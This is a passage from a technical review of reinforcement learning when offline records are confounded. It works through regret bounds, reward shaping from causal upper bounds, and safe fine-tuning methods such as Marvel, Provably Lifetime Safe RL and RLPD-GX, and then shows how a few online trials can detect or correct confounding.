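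$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{dH^2}}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sqrt{\log\det\Lambda_h^{\text{end}} - \log\det\Lambda_h^{\text{start}}}$$

where $\Lambda_h^{\text{start}}$ covers the records alone and $\Lambda_h^{\text{end}}$ covers the records and all online data for step $h$.

If the data cover all features evenly and there are $N$ recorded episodes, each term is about $\sqrt{\log(1+K/(N+d))}$. For $K = 1{,}000$ online episodes and $d = 10$ features, this is 2.1 without records, 0.83 with 1,000 recorded episodes and 0.03 with a million. The factor approaches zero when the records far outnumber the online episodes and cover every relevant feature. The controller still has to explore any feature missing from the records, however many episodes they contain.

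Wang and colleagues also consider a log whose size grows with the square of $K$, the number of online episodes. They state a rate of $N^{-1/2}$ for $\Delta_H$ in this case, but their formula gives $N^{-1/4}$. This slower rate still keeps the regret bound from growing with $K$, apart from logarithmic factors. They note that, by comparison, a 2019 algorithm by Zhang and Bareinboim, which uses records only to bound the possible effects of actions, has the same long-run regret as a purely online learner.

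### Why low regret does not make each episode safe

If the reward is 1 for finishing an episode safely and 0 otherwise, the best policy is the safest one, and regret is the expected number of extra failures compared with that policy. Suppose a controller runs 1,000 one-step episodes. In 100 of them it gives order 1, and in the rest it gives the safest order. Each use of order 1 lowers the probability of finishing safely by $0.91-0.59=0.32$, so the regret is 32, or 0.032 per episode. But in each of those 100 episodes, the chance of failure was 41 percent. If regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, a million episodes produce about 1,000 extra failures, although the average per episode falls to 0.001.

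Optimism also steers the controller towards the actions with the least data. Order 2 in the earlier example, with only 20 records, has an action bonus of about $0.22\beta$, nearly 19 times that of order 0. Because the evidence is scarce, PESCAL avoids this order and DOVI+ favours it. Favouring it is sensible when a bad trial only wastes time.

A designer could restrict DOVI+ to actions that pass Jing and Nakahira's safety condition with a margin for error. The regret theorem would then no longer apply as stated, because the restriction might exclude the best action or prevent the controller from learning about it.

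### Shaping rewards with upper bounds

If the log has no mediator, it can still speed up online learning by showing which states are worth reaching. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) uses upper bounds on the value of each state for this purpose. It derives them from the optimistic version of the causal Bellman equation, which assumes the best possible outcome wherever the demonstrator took a different action. If there are several logs, it uses the lowest bound for each state.

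The method, *potential-based reward shaping*, gives each state a score $\phi$, called its potential, and changes the reward to

$$r'_t = r_t + \phi_{t+1}(X_{t+1}) - \phi_t(X_t)$$

The learner earns extra reward for moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it again for moving back. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. With a final potential of zero, the total changes only by $-\phi_0(X_0)$, which no policy can influence. The best policies therefore stay the same, even if the potentials are poor. (The printed proposition gives both potentials the same time index, so they would not cancel if potentials change over time. The algorithm uses the correct indices.)

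Bad potentials can still slow learning. In one example, a walking robot becomes unstable, and chance determines whether a small or a big step will restore its balance. The two demonstrators could tell which step would work, but the learner cannot. One demonstrator always took the right step, and the other always took the wrong one.

| Source of the potentials | Unstable | Stable | Extra reward for regaining balance |
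|---|---|---|---|
| True best values | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Skilled demonstrator's records | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Unskilled demonstrator's records | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Upper bounds from the same records | 9.0 | 9.5 | +0.5 |

The bounds are too high by 4 in both states, so the difference between the two bounds is correct. Potentials from the unskilled demonstrator would have penalized the robot for regaining its balance.

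Li and colleagues add these potentials to an optimistic online learner and prove a regret bound. The bound requires the potentials to be at least as high as the true best values but never above $H$. For actions that the potentials help rule out early, the bound grows with $H^5$ instead of $H^6$, a tenfold improvement for a ten-step episode. For other actions, it matches the standard bound. The program that computes the potentials skips actions that never occur in a state, although the equation would assign them the highest possible value. If a skipped action is the best one, the potential may be too low to meet the bound's requirement.

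The experiments tested the method in four small grid worlds where a hidden wind pushed the learner off course. In an empty grid, all the shaping methods performed about equally. In two grids with lava, one demonstrator took a risky route but moved only when there was no wind. The fourth grid was a lava maze with three coins, two of which could be collected only by an agent that sensed the wind. Potentials based on the recorded values drew the learner towards the risky route or the two coins, where the wind was likely to push it into the lava. With the upper bounds, the learner found the best policy much faster.

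The lava is a penalty in the reward, not a safety constraint. Falling in gives a reward of −1, each step gives −0.1 and a coin gives +0.2. If we ignore the step penalty, a learner that maximises reward would accept a 10 percent chance of falling in to collect a coin. Shaping preserves this trade-off because it leaves the best policies unchanged. The theorem limits total regret, but not how often the learner falls into the lava.

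### Continuous control

In *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) extend the method to simulated robots, whose states and actions are continuous. They prove that the optimistic equation still has a unique solution, which is an upper bound, provided every action has a positive probability in every state. Continuous actions don't meet this condition, because the probability of any exact action is zero.

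Their neural network therefore only approximates the equation. It replaces action probabilities with the density of a fitted normal distribution, and it considers nearby next states instead of the best state anywhere. It also averages over the demonstrator's actions instead of taking the best one, on the assumption that the demonstrator is competent. With these approximations, the network's output may not be an upper bound, but shaping still leaves the best policies unchanged.

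Juliani and colleagues created hidden confounders by removing one or more measurements, such as a joint angle or a speed, from the robots' observations, while the demonstrators still had access to them. Across 18 such tasks, they compared several versions of soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and scored each relative to the plain version.

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
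| Plain soft actor-critic | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping with conservative Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shaping with a reward learned from demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Soft actor-critic with memory, no shaping | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Shaping with causal upper bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |

The new method scored higher than the plain algorithm in 15 of the 18 tasks, though often by less than the variation between runs. The largest gains came where the missing measurement mattered but was not essential. When the thigh joint angle was missing, a one-legged hopping robot scored 1,450 with the plain algorithm and 2,762 with the new method. When all joint positions were missing, it scored about 300 with either.

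The version with memory did far better in a few tasks. When all of the hopping robot's joint speeds were hidden, it scored 3,468, compared with 1,442 for the new method and 372 for the plain one. A network with memory can work out a missing speed from successive positions. The tasks also do not fit the memoryless model behind the theorem, because a hidden joint angle or speed carries over from one step to the next.

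None of these tasks has a safety constraint. The scores measure reward, and they do not show how often the robots fell while learning.

### Safe fine-tuning when nobody models the confounder

Other methods limit harm during the move from offline to online learning but assume that the records have no hidden confounder. The damage from confounding depends on what each method uses to assess safety. Marvel starts with a cost estimate based on the records, Provably Lifetime Safe RL measures cost online, and RLPD-GX uses an externally supplied rule.

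#### Marvel

*Marvel* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts with a policy and two Q-functions learned offline, one for reward and one for cost. Its controller chooses actions with a high value of $Q - \lambda Q_c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. If the controller just continues learning online, it is too conservative, because offline methods deliberately overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions. The offline weight may also be useless online. In one task, the offline method had a $\lambda$ of about 1,500, while online learning needed about 0.65.

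Marvel first refits both Q-functions on the same records, without the exaggeration. During online learning, it adjusts $\lambda$ according to how far the observed cost is from the budget, how long the gap has lasted and how fast the cost is changing. In one simulated task, refitting raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual costs from 0.17 to 0.83. In two tasks, Marvel found a good policy in fewer than 15 updates of three episodes each. But costs often spiked at the start, and Chen and colleagues do not prove a bound on them.

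Confounding would enter when Marvel refits the cost function. With the two-state log, the refitted function would rank action 1 as safer than action 0. When failures push the observed cost above the budget, Marvel raises $\lambda$, which strengthens the controller's preference for action 1. The controller recovers only once it has enough online data to correct the cost function itself.

#### Provably Lifetime Safe RL

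The method in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* learns a policy that takes a target total reward and a target total cost as inputs. The policy imitates the recorded actions from episodes that achieved similar totals. The actual totals can differ from the targets, so the method then tunes both inputs online.

1. Start with a pair of targets that is known to keep the expected cost within the budget.
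2. Run the policy with these targets and measure its reward and cost.
3. Use a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, to predict the cost of nearby targets and the uncertainty of each prediction.
4. Try only targets whose upper confidence limit on cost is within the budget. Explore these first, and then look for the highest reward among them.

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every pair of targets tried keeps the expected cost within the budget. It assumes that the first pair is safe, that cost changes smoothly with the targets, and that the Gaussian process describes the cost correctly. Individual episodes may still exceed the budget.

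In tests on nine simulated robot tasks, this method was the only one of seven to stay within the budget on average in every task. With the usual targets and no online tuning, the same kind of policy used 2.23 times the budget in one task. Online tuning reduced this to 0.77 times, while the reward score fell from 0.47 to 0.41.

The method measures each policy's actual cost, so the later checks do not depend on whether the policy came from confounded records. The weak point is the first pair of targets. The paper suggests choosing low targets to ensure that this pair is safe, but a low target may not produce a low cost when the records are confounded. In the two-state example, a policy with a target of zero cost imitates the decision-maker's actions in the safe cases, but without access to $W$ it still fails about 15 percent of the time in a single step. The first pair therefore needs separate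 evidence, such as a lower bound on safety that allows for confounding.

#### RLPD-GX

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates learning from safety. An external rule specifies which actions are permitted in each state. A learner proposes the action with the highest expected reward, and a "guardian" replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. The learner also excludes forbidden actions when it estimates the value of the next state, so its estimates match what the controller will do.

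The theorem proves that these estimates converge to a single solution, the best values under the rule. It does not limit the probability of harm, which depends entirely on whether the rule is right. On 26 Atari games, the method reached an average score of 3.02 times the human level, compared with 2.07 for the earlier method it builds on. In a safety test in one game, half of the method's runs lasted at least 9,634 steps before a violation, compared with 4,156 for the best alternative. Violations still occurred, so following the rule did not exclude every unsafe outcome.

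Confounded records would not affect a rule that experts derived from physics or test data, but they could still mislead the learner about which permitted action earns the most reward. The subtitle of the published version, *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), describes the safety enforcement as data-driven. A rule learned from the two-state log would permit action 1, because it never fails there. The Atari results are not evidence on this point, since players of these games have little hidden information to act on.

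### Detecting confounding with a few trials

A small experiment can show whether the records are misleading. In the two-state example, the recorded safety of action 1 is 1, so a single failure refutes it. If the true safety is 0.55, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $0.55^n$. This chance is 5.03 percent after five trials and 2.77 percent after six, so six trials are enough to detect the error with at least 95 percent probability.

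If the controller stops at the first failure, it needs about two trials on average and causes about one failure. Other questions about action 1 need more:

| Question | Trials | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|
| Is the safety 1 or 0.55? Stop at the first failure | 2 on average, at most 6 | 1 |
| Is the safety 1 or 0.55? Complete all six trials | 6 | 2.7 |
| Is the safety 0.92 or 0.55? | 15 | 7 |
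| What is the safety, to within 0.1? | 95 | 43 |
| What is the safety, to within 0.05? | 380 | 171 |

The third row covers the variant with 5 percent mistakes, where the recorded safety is 0.92. The analyst rejects the recorded figure if at least four of the 15 trials fail. This rule is wrong less than 5 percent of the time in either case. The last two rows use 95 percent confidence intervals. Detecting a large error takes far fewer trials than measuring the true safety.

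The lower an action's hidden risk, the more online trials it takes to detect. If an action never fails in the records but has a true failure risk of 1 percent, it takes about 300 trials to have a 95 percent chance of observing a failure. At a risk of 0.1 percent, it takes about 3,000. When even one failure is unacceptable, the trials should take place on a test track or in another setting where a failure does little damage.

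The trials must also cover the conditions that the controller will face. Suppose a supervisor who can see $W$ stops the controller from taking action 1 whenever $W=1$. All the remaining trials will be safe, and an analyst who discards the interrupted ones will again estimate that action 1 is safe with probability 1.

This arrangement becomes useful, however, if the log includes the supervisor's vetoes. The controller proposes action 1 on randomly chosen visits, and the analyst counts every veto as a failure. Half of the proposals then end safely, so the safety of action 1 is at least 0.5, up to sampling error. The lower bound from the records alone was 0.25, because the decision-maker often chose action 0 even when action 1 was harmless. Collecting the new data causes no actual failures, provided that the supervisor always recognises $W=1$ and vetoes in time.

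### Correcting confounding with both kinds of data

Records and trials can also be combined to estimate the true safety. Gasse and colleagues label every episode as recorded or online and fit one model with a hidden variable to all of them. This variable may influence the action in recorded episodes but not in online ones. Averaging over it then gives the effect of an action that the controller sets itself. They prove that the method is correct and that, with unlimited records, it has better guarantees than learning from online data alone.

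In the two-state example, the decision-maker chose action 1 on a quarter of visits, always safely. If $q$ is the safety that action 1 would have had on the other visits, its overall safety is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75\,q$$

The records supply everything except $q$, which is 0.4. If five out of six online trials fail, the trials alone give an estimated safety of 17 percent, but the records rule out anything below 25 percent. Joshi and colleagues' combined bounds also use records to limit the conclusions that can be drawn from trial results. Both approaches require the hidden conditions to be as common during the trials as in the records.

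The combination works better if the earlier decision-maker is still available. On each visit, the decision-maker first states which action they would choose, like the physician whose first inclination Zhang and Bareinboim used. If they would choose action 1, the records show how safe it is on those visits, so the controller tries action 1 only on the other visits, to measure $q$. Estimating the overall safety to within 0.05 then takes about 207 trials instead of 380. The failure rate in these trials is higher, 60 percent instead of 45, but the total number of failures drops from about 171 to 124.
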